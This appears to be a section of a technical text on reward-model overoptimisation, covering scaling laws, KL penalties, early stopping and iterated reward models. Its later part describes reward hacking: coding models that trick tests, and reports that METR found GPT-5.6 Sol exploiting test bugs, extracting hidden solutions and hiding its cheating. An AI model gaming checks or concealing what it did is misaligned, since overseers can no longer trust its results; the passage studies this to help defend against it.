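Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) extended these results in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to human ones. Correcting for answer length, which such models tend to exploit, didn't stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

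Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, $M$, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. In a simplified model where the quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, they prove that the average gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

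Here $K$ is the limit on the KL divergence and $p$ is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. The first term matches the early part of Gao's curves, which rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. The second is a ceiling that depends on the data and rises very slowly as comparisons are added. With $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37%.

Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and covered the same range of $M$. For a proxy with 0.6 billion parameters, a formula based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold scores, compared with 99.0% for one based on $\ln M$ and 57.1% for one based on $M$ itself. This is strong evidence that extra comparisons bring quickly diminishing returns, but the exact formula is less certain.

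The proof doesn't explain why the gold score falls after the peak. It concerns an ideal proxy, which scores each answer by its expected quality given all the comparisons and is correct on average however strongly a policy optimises it. The fall must therefore come from the ways a trained reward model differs from that ideal. Aouad and colleagues' "gold" scores, like Gao's, come from a model, so neither study includes the errors that people make when they compare answers. In an older experiment that Gao and colleagues mention, for example, a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball.

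### KL penalties and early stopping

The usual protection against over-optimisation is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$. The policy then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\hat r$ is the proxy score. As with the softer teacher in self-distillation, the best policy weights the original probability of each answer by $e^{\hat r/\lambda}$.

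Suppose the original model produces an exploit once in 1,000 answers and its other answers all have the same score. The new policy uses the exploit more than half the time once the exploit scores about $6.9\lambda$ above the rest, so a larger $\lambda$ blocks more exploits. But an excellent answer that the original model writes once in 1,000 attempts needs the same score advantage to become as common. The penalty discourages all rare behaviour, which is a serious drawback when the aim is to make rare successes common.

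In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty was no better than stopping training early. It raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence, but the gold score depended only on that divergence. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

Aouad and colleagues suggest setting the limit on the KL divergence near $\ln(pM)$, so ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit by about 2.3 nats. Because $p$ is hard to measure for a real dataset, the rule is more useful for deciding how much to raise an existing limit than for choosing the first one.

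Early stopping deals with the decline directly. The trainer periodically checks the policy on a measure that training doesn't optimise, such as fresh human judgements, and keeps the version that scores best. This works whatever the shape of the curve, but good independent measurements are expensive. The measure also becomes less reliable the more it is used for selection. Choosing among 20 versions is mild selection, but if a team uses the same measure to choose among hundreds of runs, it becomes another proxy.

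A trainer can also use new human judgements to update the reward model as the policy changes. If $k$ rounds of updates divide the total distance $d$ equally, Gao and colleagues calculate that the final gold score rises by $\beta d \ln k$. The calculation assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. Neither assumption has been tested much. Each round also requires new labels.

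### The task reward is also a proxy

A verifiable reward removes the reward model, but passing a set of tests is still only a proxy for writing a correct program. A game's score is also a proxy. In a boat-racing game that Skalse and colleagues mention, an agent drove in circles to collect power-ups instead of following the course.

Hard tasks make this worse. Suppose a coding model solves a problem honestly in 0.1% of attempts and tricks the tests in 1%. Ten of every eleven rewarded attempts are then tricks, so reinforcement learning mostly makes the model better at cheating. If the honest pass rate were 50%, tricks would make up only 2% of rewarded attempts. This is another reason to raise a model's pass rate with mid-training before starting reinforcement learning.

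Recent models do exploit tests. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done. OpenAI acknowledges cases of cheating and made-up research results in its own documentation, as quoted by R&D World.

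GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR doesn't consider either estimate of the model's time horizon reliable. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gives more than 270 hours, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

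These results concern a finished model, so they can't show which part of its training led to the cheating. Rewards for passing tests are an obvious possible cause. The comparison with other models also depends on how much of their cheating METR detected.

The natural remedy is to detect cheating during training and give it no reward. In the example above, a detector that catches 90% of tricks reduces rewarded tricks from 1% of attempts to 0.1%, the same as the honest pass rate. Half of the rewarded attempts are still tricks, all of which the detector missed, so training now favours cheating that is hard to detect.

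A trainer can also keep some tests out of the reward and stop training when the model's results on the two sets of tests begin to diverge. This exposes programs written only to pass the rewarded tests, but it leaves fewer tests for training. It won't expose a model that has learned to tamper with both sets.
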